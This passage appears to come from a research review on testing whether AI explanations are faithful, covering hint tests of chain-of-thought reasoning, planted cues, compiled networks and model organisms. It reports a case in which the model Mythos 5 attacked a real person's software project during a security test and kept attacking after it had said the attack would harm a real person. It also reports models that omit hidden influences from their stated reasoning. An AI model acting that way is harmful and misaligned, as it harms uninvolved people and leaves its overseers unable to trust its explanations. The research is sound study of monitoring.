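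| *p* without hint | *p* with hint | Switch | Switch if the hint had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

In the bottom row, the hint cuts the probability of any other answer from 10% to 4%. The hint test discards most of these cases because the model usually gives the hinted answer on the first run. Nearly all the switches it keeps would have happened without the hint. An explanation that left out the hint would omit a real influence, but a score based on switches would almost never count that omission. The test therefore measures how often models mention a hint that changed their answer, which may differ from how often they mention a hint that influenced it.

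The experiment also shows why researchers have to specify which cue they are testing. The dog's suggestion shifted answers about as much as the friend's, and the professor's shifted them more. Comparing prompts with and without the professor's hint measures reliance on the whole hint, so a researcher who wants to measure reliance on the professor's authority would have to compare the professor's hint with the dog's. Even if a model's reasoning defers to the professor's expertise, that expertise may not have caused the answer, since almost any suggestion might have had the same effect.

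### What counts as a mention

Young ran the hint test on 12 reasoning models with openly available weights, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. The 498 questions came from MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. Five of the six hints produced 10,276 switches in total. The sixth, which moved the suggested answer to the top of the list without adding any text, produced few.

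Claude Sonnet 4, another Anthropic model, classified the reasoning in each case. By its classifications, the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of switches, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In a second procedure, Young searched the reasoning for keywords such as "professor" and sent the cases without a match to a panel of three other models.

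| The hint attributes the answer to | Switches | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

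The two procedures differ by 43 points on the professor hint because the word search counts any mention of it, while Claude Sonnet 4 was told to judge whether the hint was "load-bearing", meaning that the reasoning depends on it to reach the answer. Suppose a model writes that the professor favours B, works through the chemistry, and concludes that B is right. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 may decide that the answer depended on the chemistry and not on the hint.

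The judge's question does not suit the test. The validator should determine whether the answer depended on the hint, and the switch was supposed to settle that. The judge has only the model's account, which is what is being tested, so it can fairly decide whether the text *presents* the hint as a reason, but not whether the hint was one. The looser criterion may be more useful for someone monitoring a model, because a reader who sees the professor's name at least knows that the hint was there.

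Some models rank very differently under the two procedures in the published rates, although Young says the ranking stays stable. Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh by Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts, at 68.3%, and first by the other procedure, at 98.9%. OLMo-3.1-32B-Think drops from third to ninth. There were no hand-labelled cases to check which procedure was closer to a person's reading.

Chance switches may also account for part of the difference between hints. Young ran each question only once without a hint and did not correct for chance. If each kind of hint had 200 chance switches, and the model acknowledged the hint in none of them, the true rate of acknowledgement would be about 51% for the model's earlier answer and 85% for the stolen key. The gap would shrink from 44 points to 33. The actual number of chance switches is unknown, and chance can't explain the whole ranking of hints, since the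 professor's hint produced more switches than the metadata but a lower rate of acknowledgement.

Results also depend on which text counts as the explanation. A keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers shown to the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young reads this as suppression, although a short final answer leaves out most of the reasoning anyway.

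Zaman and Srivastava compared two judges with human labels on 100 switches. A judge built on the open model gpt-oss-20b agreed with the human labels 80% of the time. The error rates imply that people found 16 acknowledgements, and that this judge caught 5 of them and wrongly added 9 others. Its total of 14 was close to the human count, even though most of its individual finds were wrong. A judge built on GPT-4o agreed with the human labels more often, 87% of the time, but it caught only 4 of the 16 and reported 5 in total. It would have put the share of unmentioned hints at 95%, compared with 84% according to the human labels.

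### Whether an unmentioned hint makes the reasoning unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava object to the conclusion people draw from the hint test. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models, three sets of questions and three hints: a professor's opinion, an answer in metadata tags, and black squares next to the suggested option. In every combination, the model failed to mention the hint in about 80% or more of the cases where it switched its answer.

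Some of these results are much stronger evidence than others. When Google's Gemma 3 4B received metadata hints on 2,376 science questions, it switched its answer on 2,282, and the judge found a mention of the hint in only 10 of those cases. Chance could not produce so many switches. With the black squares, the same model switched on only 69 of the 2,376, and chance might account for many of those. Zaman and Srivastava report no correction for chance.

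They then applied two other measures to the cases that the hint test had labelled unfaithful. One, called *filler tokens*, replaces the written reasoning with three dots and counts the reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. By this measure, more than 20% of these cases were faithful in many of the combinations. The highest share was about 60%, for Llama 3.2 3B with black squares.

The other measure involves training the model to unlearn one step of its reasoning at a time. The reasoning counts as faithful if unlearning any step changes the answer the model gives when it doesn't write out its reasoning. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the cases that Zaman and Srivastava could test this way passed, whatever the hint and question set. Gemma's rates were usually lower. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that no single measure captures faithfulness and that the hint test wrongly classifies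 *incomplete* explanations as unfaithful. An explanation in words has to compress what happened in the network, so it will leave out some influences.

But both measures test whether the reasoning affects the answer, and it can do so without being an accurate account of how the model reached the answer. In one of Zaman and Srivastava's examples, the hint led a model to reinterpret an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay clear. If the answer depended on that argument, the filler-token measure would count the reasoning as faithful, although a reader couldn't tell why the model had stretched the meaning.

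The reasoning often failed the filler-token measure too in the cases where reliance on the hint was clearest. When dots replaced its reasoning, Gemma kept the hinted answer in 81% of the cases where the hint was in metadata and the reasoning had not mentioned it. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, kept the hinted answer in 470 of 471 cases on one question set.

**More samples.** Zaman and Srivastava reasoned that if a model omits the hint only to save space, further attempts should sometimes include it. They drew 128 responses per question and kept those that switched to the hinted answer. If *n* responses switched and *c* of these mention the hint, the chance that a random draw of *k* of them includes at least one mention is

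1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With the professor's hint and 16 draws, this reached nearly 0.9 for Gemma and stayed below 0.5 for the other two small models. With the metadata and the black squares, it hardly rose for most models.

They treat the rise as a sign of incompleteness and argue that luck would have produced similar growth for every hint. But the formula rises with *k* whenever some responses mention the hint and others don't. If each response mentions it with probability 0.1, a user who reads one explanation has a 10% chance of seeing the hint mentioned, while the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses is 81%. If the probability is 0.001, the chance in 16 responses is under 2%. Differences in how often models mention each hint are therefore enough to produce both the steep curves and the flat ones.

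**Influence through the reasoning.** In the most informative experiment, Zaman and Srivastava separated two routes by which the hint could act, a simple form of mediation analysis. Let *x* be the question, *x*ₕ the question with the hint, *c* the reasoning written without the hint, and *c*ₕ the reasoning written with the hint but not mentioning it. If *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, the average effects are

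direct: *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

through the reasoning: *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

The second line attaches the reasoning written under the hint to a prompt without the hint. With the professor's hint, this raised the probability of the hinted answer for all three small models on all three question sets. The direct effect was generally larger for the metadata hint, and the effect through the reasoning was larger for the black squares. For Qwen-3-32B, the metadata hint produced reasoning that lowered the probability of the hinted answer.

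An unmentioned hint can therefore act through the reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that the reasoning is more than a rationalisation written after the fact. The experiment doesn't quite show that, since a model could settle on B because of the hint and then write an argument for B. That argument would probably still favour B if it were moved to a prompt without the hint.

People who use the hint test have a different worry, which these findings don't resolve. Young writes that monitoring gives "a false sense of security" if models don't acknowledge what influences them. Luo and colleagues warn that an omitted influence can change a decision without a human monitor noticing. They chose hints for their tests because the researcher knows exactly what was planted. They divide unfaithfulness into incompleteness, where an explanation omits an influence, and *unsoundness*, where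 it credits something that had no influence.

Part of the dispute is therefore about what "unfaithful" means. Zaman and Srivastava accept that the hint test usefully measures whether a model's explanation mentions a known influence, and they are right that omitting the hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. For monitoring, though, reasoning that passes a hint's influence on to the answer without mentioning it may be worse than reasoning that has no effect on the answer, because a reader sees a plausible argument and has no reason to look further.

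### Comparing each concept's effect with its mentions

The hint test checks only whether an explanation leaves out one added cue that influenced the answer. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) test all the concepts already in a question, and they also check whether explanations credit concepts the model didn't rely on. In their opening example, GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, chose between a man and a woman applying for a nursing job, and preferred the woman in 74% of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, the model still preferred the woman, now the other candidate, in 70% of runs. Its explanations cited age, skills and traits but never gender.

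The method gives each concept two numbers. The *causal effect*, a relative of the concept effects that Abraham and colleagues measured, is the average distance between the model's answers to the edited question and to the original:

CE = average of *D*( *P*(answer | edited question) ‖ *P*(answer | original question) ).

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. For the gender swap it is 0.7 log(0.7/0.26) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.74), or about 0.42. The *explanation-implied effect*, EE, is the share of explanations that credit the concept, which is 0 for gender. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between the two numbers across its concepts.

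Matton and colleagues used GPT-4o to list the concepts, edit the questions and read the explanations. They collected 50 responses to each version of 60 questions, 30 designed to reveal social bias and 30 from medical licensing exams. Because they used all the responses instead of only those where the answer changed, their measure also detects cues that reinforce an answer.

In one question, a low-income man at a bake sale asks for help with measurements, a rich man checks the oven, and the model has to pick who is incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always chose "undetermined" and cited what the men were doing as its reason. The men's actions had an effect of only 0.03 on its answers, while their wealth, which it never cited, had an effect of 0.64. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often picked the man who asked for help. Its explanations had attributed its caution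 to the question's ambiguity, but the question was just as ambiguous without the wealth. Matton and colleagues suspect that safety training makes the model refuse to choose when social identity is involved.

The medical questions produced similar mismatches. In a question about a patient who collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental status on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer, at 0.32, but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

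These comparisons of single concepts are more informative than the overall scores. On the social questions GPT-3.5 scored 0.75, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.62 and GPT-4o 0.56, but the 90% intervals overlap heavily, and GPT-3.5's runs from 0.42 to 1.00. The scores are also correlations, so they don't reflect how large the effects are. Concepts with effects of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 and mention rates of 30%, 60% and 90% would score 1, even though none of them mattered much. In the bake-sale question, all three of Claude's effects round to 0.03, yet it scored 0.45. That score must come from tiny differences between the effects and from the statistical model, which uses information from the other questions.

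Luo and colleagues used both kinds of test on the same models, and the results moved in opposite directions. When they told Qwen3.5-9B to ignore the user's opinion, its score on the hint test fell from 0.225 to 0.019, while its correlation between effects and mentions rose from 0.27 to 0.48. A likely reason is that the instruction made the hint less influential, so explanations that left it out were more often correct. The hint test score doesn't reflect this, because it includes only the cases in which the model still switches. The correlation came from a subset of questions on which the hint had originally changed the answer, so the two scores don't cover quite the same cases.

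### Facts that changed a model's answers but not its actions

A researcher can also ask a model about the facts behind its behaviour, but its answers may not match what causes that behaviour. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project belonging to a real person who was not involved in the test. It had described the people it targeted as simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether evidence that they were real would have stopped it.

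The researchers took the summary of earlier work that the model was using just before it submitted the code. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator standing in for the internet, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four facts were added, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 facts. The added facts were the cue, and by this test Mythos 5 relied on them in its answers but not in its decision to attack.

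When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, the model continued the attack in only 3 of 25 runs. The summary could therefore affect the attack, even though the 16 facts had made no difference.

The model's belief about the maintainer may still have played a part. While working on the task, Mythos 5 sometimes reasoned that the maintainer was simulated, despite the additions. It often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers use such files too. The added facts may have changed what it concluded when questioned but not while attacking. Either way, its answers to questions were a poor guide to what would stop it.

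The size of the mismatch depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether an attack would cause harm, six of the seven models tested often attacked in situations where they had answered yes. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch was clear just in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

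## Planting a cue that the model has to use

A behavioural counterfactual measures how much an existing model relies on a cue, and it may show that the model barely uses it. To test explainers, researchers need many models that do use the cue. They can try to create these by planting a cue, or adding it to the training data so that it predicts the label, but a network may ignore the planted cue and learn other features instead, as happened with the timestamped X-rays.

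### Dogs, birds and backgrounds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) put every bird in their training images in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The network trained on these images then told sky from bamboo with 97% accuracy on pictures without animals.

This is the dog-and-bird benchmark that Zhou and colleagues retested. Their network also did well on the animals alone, so the 97% doesn't justify an answer key in which only the background counts.

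The benchmark had a second answer key with a different flaw. The researchers first compared the maps of 15 explainers with a key in which only the background is bright, using an index of visual similarity with a maximum of 1. Thirteen explainers scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. To make the second key, the researchers weighted the first by each explainer's own map of the background without the animal. Every explainer then scored at least 0.78. VarGrad, which maps how much the gradient varies over noisy copies of the image, went from 0.075 to 0.98. An explainer scores well on the second key if it produces similar maps of the background with and without the animal, whether or not those maps correctly show what the network relies on.

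The spurious score that Adebayo and colleagues used two years later is a better check, because the cue has to outweigh the rest of the image. Zhou and colleagues instead change the labels so a network can't do well without the cue.

### Flipping labels to force reliance

Suppose a hospital has X-rays with correct labels and no watermarks. Zhou and colleagues' argument then goes as follows:

1. Keep each image's label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise.
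2. Add a watermark to every image whose new label is positive.
3. Consider a network that doesn't use the watermark. At best, the rest of the image reveals the original label, which matches the new label with probability *r*. Always giving the opposite answer would match with probability 1 − *r*. The network's expected accuracy on new images is therefore at most max(*r*, 1 − *r*).
4. If a trained network's expected accuracy is higher than this, it must use the watermark, because nothing else in the image carries information about the flips.

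The ceiling is 70% when *r* = 0.7 and 50% when *r* = 0.5, at which point the medical signs don't help predict the label. The test images must be new to the network, since it could memorise the flipped labels of its training images.

On a finite test set, a network that ignores the watermark can beat the ceiling by luck. If the ceiling is *q* and there are *N* test images, the chance that such a network gets *k* or more right is at most

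Σ C(*N*, *n*) *q*ⁿ (1 − *q*)ᴺ⁻ⁿ, summed over *n* from *k* to *N*.

With 200 test images and *r* = 0.5, an accuracy of 60% means 120 correct answers. The chance of getting at least that many without the watermark is about 0.003, which is good evidence that the network uses the watermark. At *r* = 0.7, an accuracy of 75% means 150 correct answers. The chance of getting at least that many without the watermark is about 0.07, so the result doesn't establish that the network uses it. With 2,000 images, the chance of reaching 75% without the watermark would be less than one in a million.

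Training more networks also raises the chance of wrongly accepting one. If a researcher trained 100 networks that all ignored the watermark and accepted any that reached 60% at *r* = 0.5, the chance of accepting at least one would be about one in four. A stricter threshold, such as the 95% that Zhou and colleagues required, avoids this.

### Regions where the cue is absent

The answer key has to cover more than the watermark. If positive images have a watermark at the top edge and negative images have one at the bottom, a network could use only the top edge and classify an image as negative when there is no watermark there. The correct heat map for a negative image would then highlight the empty top edge, but a key that covered only the bottom watermark would count this map as wrong.

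Zhou and colleagues therefore use the *joint effective region*, the union of all the regions that any version of the planted change can affect. If the watermark can appear anywhere inside a rectangle, the key is the whole rectangle, whether or not the image has the watermark. They point out that the dog-and-bird benchmark had a similar problem, because the background stops at the animal's outline and so reveals its shape.

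### Reliance on the cue and on other features

Accuracy above the ceiling proves that the network uses the cue, but not that it uses only the cue. Suppose a network reaches 95% accuracy with *r* = 0.7. Of every 100 images, about 30 have flipped labels. The network gets 5 of the 100 wrong, so on at least 25 of those 30 it gives the answer that fits the watermark and contradicts the medical signs. On the other 70, the watermark and the medical signs agree, so the accuracy doesn't show how much each contributes.

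Setting *r* to 0.5 and requiring near-perfect accuracy means that other features can decide only a few answers. They could still change the predicted probability without changing the answer, so a heat map that gives the bird's plumage a small score isn't necessarily wrong.

For *r* above 0.5, Zhou and colleagues derive a range from the Shapley values behind SHAP. In a network with perfect accuracy, the planted region should get at least 1.5 − *r* of the credit, so at least 70% when *r* is 0.8. This range is a poor standard for judging explanations when *r* is close to 1. With no flipped labels, a network could classify perfectly from the original features and ignore the watermark, yet the formula would still give the watermark half the credit. The same problem arose with Janzing and colleagues' two identical features. It occurs because the calculation depends on what the watermark reveals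 about the label in the data, and not only on what the network does with it. The experiments with *r* = 0.5 are therefore the ones to trust.

### How the explainers scored

In those experiments, Zhou and colleagues used photographs of pairs of similar bird species. They altered the images of one class with a watermark, blurred edges, a darker centre, a stripe of shifted colours or a stripe of noise. They trained 100 networks and examined the 70% that had more than 95% accuracy. In a good heat map, nearly all of the total score should fall inside the joint region.

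None of the five explainers did this consistently. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of its attribution inside regions that covered an average of 40% of the image, where a random map would have placed 40%. The explainers often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence, so they could mislead people about the reason for a negative prediction. SHAP also placed a higher share on larger watermarks than on smaller ones, although users need an explainer most when the watermark is hard to see.

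Zhou and colleagues then tested *attention weights* on text. A network uses these weights to combine its representations of the words before it decides, and people sometimes read them as a measure of importance. The researchers randomly labeled beer reviews positive or negative, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in those labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The network reached over 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. But the articles received 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. This is probably because the network reads the whole text in both directions before it assigns the weights, so its representation of "beer" may already include information about the article in front of it.

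In another version, only the articles in the first half of each review matched the label, and those in the second half were decoys. Over 11 training runs, the networks put an average of 15.9% of their attention on the informative articles, with a standard deviation of 25.7 percentage points. With that much variation, a test on a single network could have supported almost any conclusion about attention. One network put all its attention on the informative articles, which would have looked like a success.

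*Rationale models* did better. These pick some of the words and classify the text from those words alone, so a model with high accuracy must have picked at least some informative ones. When every article was informative, the models selected the articles almost perfectly, except for one that tended to pick the first few words of a review. When there were decoys, the models often selected those too.

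### A control model that never saw the cue

Flipping the labels of a whole data set produces a network that is useless for its original task. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) wanted networks that use a planted cue but otherwise work normally. They started with two data sets of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments that people had labelled as toxic or not. They enlarged each data set by 20% with copies of existing texts, inserted invented tokens at random positions in the copies, and labelled each copy according to those tokens alone.

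The researchers planted three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, one token means label 0 and another means label 1. In the second, these tokens determine the label only if a third token is also present. In the last, two tokens appear together and their order determines the label. For the shortcuts with more than one token, the researchers also put single tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that no token indicated the label by itself.

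They then made two checks on a test set in which every text contained a shortcut and the label followed from it:

- The network trained with the shortcut should get close to 100%. Every network scored at least 99.7%.
- A control network of the same type, trained only on the original data, should do no better than chance. Every control scored 50%.

The first result alone does not rule out that the networks predicted the labels from something else in the texts. The control makes this unlikely, because a network that had learned the ordinary task from the same kind of text could not predict the labels at all. On the original test sets, the shortcut networks lost at most 0.6 percentage points of accuracy on average. The answer key applies only to texts that contain a shortcut, because the network has to use ordinary words on other texts.

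For each explainer, the researchers measured precision, the share of its top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut. They counted only the top token for the simplest shortcut and the top two for the others. The table gives the results on the longer film reviews for BERT and for an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word.

| Explainer | LSTM: one token | LSTM: token in context | LSTM: order | BERT: one token | BERT: token in context | BERT: order |
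|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients from a zero baseline | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| LIME with 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

All four explainers look nearly perfect on the LSTM with a one-token shortcut, so testing only that case would have missed the differences between them. Gradient size was the best choice for BERT but one of the worst for the LSTM's two-token shortcuts, where it typically found only about half the tokens.

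Small changes to a method mattered as much as the choice of method. The gradient for a word is a long list of numbers that has to be reduced to a single score. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the numbers instead of measuring their overall size, precision on BERT fell to between 0.34 and 0.46 across all the data sets and shortcuts, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel. However, all these results come from a single training run, and the attention experiments show how much runs can differ.

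### Planting a rule through the labels alone

In *Data Staining*, Sippy, Bansal and Weld (2020) left the texts as they were and changed only some labels. They chose two words at random, found the training reviews that contained both, and gave all of those reviews whichever label was less common among them. Before testing any explainer, they checked that the model followed this rule at least 90% of the time on new reviews; the average was 95%. They tested the explainers only on reviews whose original label the rule had reversed, where the rest of the text usually favours the original label.

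This check shows that the model behaves as if it used the two words. But if another word always appears alongside one of them, the model may use that word instead, and a faithful explainer would score lower for naming it. Sippy and colleagues acknowledge this. They repeat the test with different random words and use the scores only to compare explainers, arguing that the error affects all explainers equally on average.

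Repeating the test with many rules doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose two words always occur together and the researcher picks one of them for the rule at random. The training data are the same either way, so which word the model relies on can't depend on which one the researcher picked. Over many rules, a faithful explainer would name the researcher's word half the time, and so would an explainer that guessed between the two, so their average scores wouldn't show which one is faithful.

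The researchers did have some evidence that such substitutions were rare in their data. The strongest correlation between any two words was 0.62. They also trained logistic regressions and decision trees, whose most important features anyone can read off directly, and those features were always the two chosen words. This suggests that the black-box models used the same words, but doesn't prove it.

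A simple explainer that picks out the words whose removal changes the output most did better than LIME and SHAP on most of the black-box models. Sippy and colleagues found this surprising because the explainer ignores interactions between words. It may have done well because the rule requires both words, so removing either one cancels it. If either word alone had been enough, removing only one would have changed nothing.

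### Testing every combination

These methods don't show whether the model also uses something else. Researchers can find out if they can test every combination of features. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) made this possible with very simple images. Each is a black square that may contain a letter (A, B or neither), a large box and a small box, which gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. The objects' positions vary at random.

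One of their rules is that an image is positive only if both boxes are present. They trained a network on images from all 12 combinations of features and found nearly perfect accuracy on new images from each. If the answer stays the same whether the image contains an A, a B or no letter, the letter has no effect on the decision. Testing every combination therefore provides a behavioural counterfactual for every feature at once. The test is less complete for some of their other rules, which leave two or four combinations undefined.

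The simplest rules depended on one object, and most explainers placed more than half of their total score on that object. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation were among the exceptions. Adding irrelevant objects to an image made the maps worse even when the rule stayed the same. Other rules were more complex. In one, the small box determined whether the network should use the large box or the letter. Under these complex rules, only one explainer succeeded on every combination the researchers scored, and it did so for only one rule. Integrated gradients highlighted nearly every object under every rule, so a user couldn't have told from the maps which rule the network followed.

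### Comparing two networks

All of these tests require knowing which features a network uses. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) requires knowing only that a feature matters more to one network than to another. Yang and Kim pasted photographs of 10 kinds of object into 10 kinds of scene, using every combination equally often. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. A good explainer should score the object higher for the first network than for the second.

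Each object appeared equally often in every scene, so the object was no help in naming the scene. Removing the objects cut the object network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, about chance, while the scene network's rose from 94.0% to 95.5%. Replacing the scenes with grey had the opposite effect. Zhou and colleagues argue that a network may also fail on such edited images because the images are unlike its training data. But each network stayed accurate when the edit left its own target in place, so the unfamiliarity of the images alone is unlikely to explain the drops to chance.

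Grad-CAM and the concept-based method TCAV distinguished the two networks best. Grad-CAM makes a coarse map from one of a network's last layers. Guided backpropagation gave similar maps for both networks.

In a second experiment, Yang and Kim pasted a dog into every training image of some scenes, varying the number of scenes from one to ten and always including the bamboo forest. When they removed the dog from the bamboo images, accuracy on those images fell by 14 to 21 points if the dog had appeared in six scenes or fewer, and hardly at all if it had appeared in seven or more. Reliance on the dog therefore seems to have dropped suddenly as it appeared in more scenes, rather than gradually as they had expected. Even when only the bamboo images had a dog in training, the network recognised 78% of them with the dog removed, which supports Zhou and colleagues' point that a network can use the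 scene even when a planted object would be enough.

### Networks with hand-written weights

A researcher can avoid the uncertainty of training by writing the network's rule directly into its weights. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, argue for this with a small demonstration. They trained a network on two images, one with two rectangles and the other with two circles. Each image had one shape in the centre and the other near an edge. The network classified both images correctly, and still did so when it saw only the shape near the edge, but it did no better than chance when it saw only the central shape. Although both shapes predicted the label, the network had learned to use only the one near the edge.

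Their hand-written network finds the most common of several target colours in an image. Colours are made of red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, so the network has to recognise particular whole numbers. It does this with the only non-linear operation in many neural networks, max(0, *x*). Let

above(*x*, *i*) = max(0, max(0, *x* − *i*) − max(0, *x* − *i* − 1)),

which is 1 if the whole number *x* is greater than *i* and 0 otherwise. To recognise the number 5, the network computes

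max(0, above(*x*, 4) − above(*x*, 5)).

For *x* = 5 this is 1 − 0 = 1, for *x* = 6 it is 1 − 1 = 0, and for *x* = 4 it is 0. A pixel has the target colour if all three of its values match. Later layers count the matching pixels for each colour. By construction, every pixel of a target colour matters equally, and pixels of the other target colours count against that colour.

Zhang and colleagues could therefore test whether explainers get the direction of an influence right, which isn't possible with most planted cues. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels but often confused those that supported the answer with those that opposed it. Integrated gradients passed the test when its starting image had the true background colour, a very dark grey with all three colour values at 20, but failed when it started from black, a common default that looks almost the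 same to a person.

The researchers also built a version that reacts unpredictably to colours it isn't meant to receive, as a trained network might. They used it to check insertion, a common test of explainers that adds pixels in order of their scores and measures the output. The test's ranking of explainers had a correlation of 0.42 with the true ranking in the well-behaved network, but only 0.02 in the unpredictable version, because the partly filled images contained colours that set off arbitrary reactions.

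### Compiled transformers

With the hand-written colour network, researchers know which pixels the model relies on. To score a circuit analysis, they also need to know what each internal component does. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) provides this for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. It is a compiler that turns a short, readable program into the weights of a transformer that carries it out. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers, which process each position separately.

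One such program computes, at each position, the share of the letters so far that are "x". For the input "xacx" the answers are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. In the compiled network, the first MLP marks each position with 1 if it holds an "x" and 0 if not, and the second attention layer averages these marks over the current and earlier positions. The first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing and are there only because the architecture requires them, so a circuit analysis that gave either of them a role would be wrong.

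Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of a compiled network's weights and activations are zero, and each variable in the program has its own space, whereas trained networks often store many features in overlapping form. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses compiled networks as templates for training more realistic ones. Of its 86 transformers, 85 follow Tracr programs, and the other follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

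Their training uses *interchange interventions*, which run a network on one input while giving one component the activations it would have on another input. Suppose the program that measures the share of "x" runs on "xa" and outputs ½. If we replace its marks with those from "xx", the output becomes 1. The trained network should also output 1 when we make the same replacement in the component that is supposed to hold the marks.

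An earlier version of this training stopped there, so a network could pass every test and still compute part of its output outside the intended circuit. Gupta and colleagues add a penalty for any change in the output when they replace the activations of a component that has no role in the program. For "xa", the output has to stay at ½. They trained their main networks until both kinds of replacement gave the right result on every validation example. Networks trained without the penalty often had components outside the circuit that affected the output.

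The guarantee covers only inputs like those in the task, because the unused components might still affect the output on other inputs. The networks are also small, and each does a single task. But they resemble ordinary trained networks more closely than compiled ones do, both in their weights and in how their accuracy changes when researchers disable the components that a circuit-finding method has rejected. Earlier comparisons had not settled whether a method called ACDC finds the correct circuits more reliably than one called subnetwork probing, but tests on these networks showed that it does.

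### Whether easy tests predict failure on natural networks

The developer of an explanation method could object that these tests don't resemble real use. The tokens Bastings and colleagues planted don't appear in ordinary English, and a watermark has sharp edges and covers only a limited area. In Zech and colleagues' chest X-rays, by contrast, signs of the hospital were spread over most of the image. Hand-written networks are even less like real use than planted tokens and watermarks.

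Yang and Kim reply that their benchmark is easier than real images, so a method that fails it will probably fail harder tests too. Kim and colleagues similarly regard their results as a rough upper limit on how well explainers will do in practice. They found some evidence for this when they replaced the black backgrounds with photographs of baseball stadiums and the explainers' scores fell, even for simple rules.

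Zhang and colleagues make the reply more precise. To claim that an explainer is faithful for a whole class of networks is to claim that it scores above some threshold on every network in the class. A single network on which it scores below the threshold refutes the claim, however artificial that network is. This is a fair test because developers often present their methods as suitable for any network of a given type.

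It is weaker evidence about how often the explainer fails on natural networks, because a task that is easy for people isn't always easy for an explainer. The part of the colour network that recognises the number 5 responds only between 4 and 6 and is flat everywhere else. A gradient-based method gets no signal from the flat parts, and few trained networks would be as abrupt. Failure on one type of network also may not carry over to another. In Bastings and colleagues' results, the size of the gradient did badly on the LSTM and very well on BERT.

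Passing is even harder to generalise from, because an explainer that finds an invented token may still miss a natural cue that consists of many weak signs. Zhou and colleagues recommend a dry run, in which developers train models that are certain to use a known feature and try their explainer on those. The result will be most useful if these models have the same architecture as the one under investigation and are trained on similar data, and if the planted cue resembles the cues the developers are worried about.

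## Language models trained to have a known behaviour

Researchers know exactly how a compiled transformer works, but it can't hold a conversation. To test methods for reading the internals of a full language model, they usually train an existing model further until it shows a chosen behaviour. The result is called a *model organism*, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. For example, in *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained small models to mention submarines when a user asks about a military subject. The military subject is the *trigger*, and mentioning submarines is the behaviour.

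A short description of the trigger and the behaviour serves as the answer key. In a typical test, an explainer turns the model's activations into words, an investigator who doesn't know the behaviour uses those words to guess what it is, and a judge compares the guess with the key. The investigator and the judge are usually language models too. Unlike the key for a compiled transformer, this one doesn't specify which components produce the behaviour, so it can't be used to score a circuit analysis.

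Four explainers appear often in these tests:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations.
- *Steering* adds a vector to the activations while the model writes. In many of these tests the vector is the average difference between the organism's activations and those of the original model.
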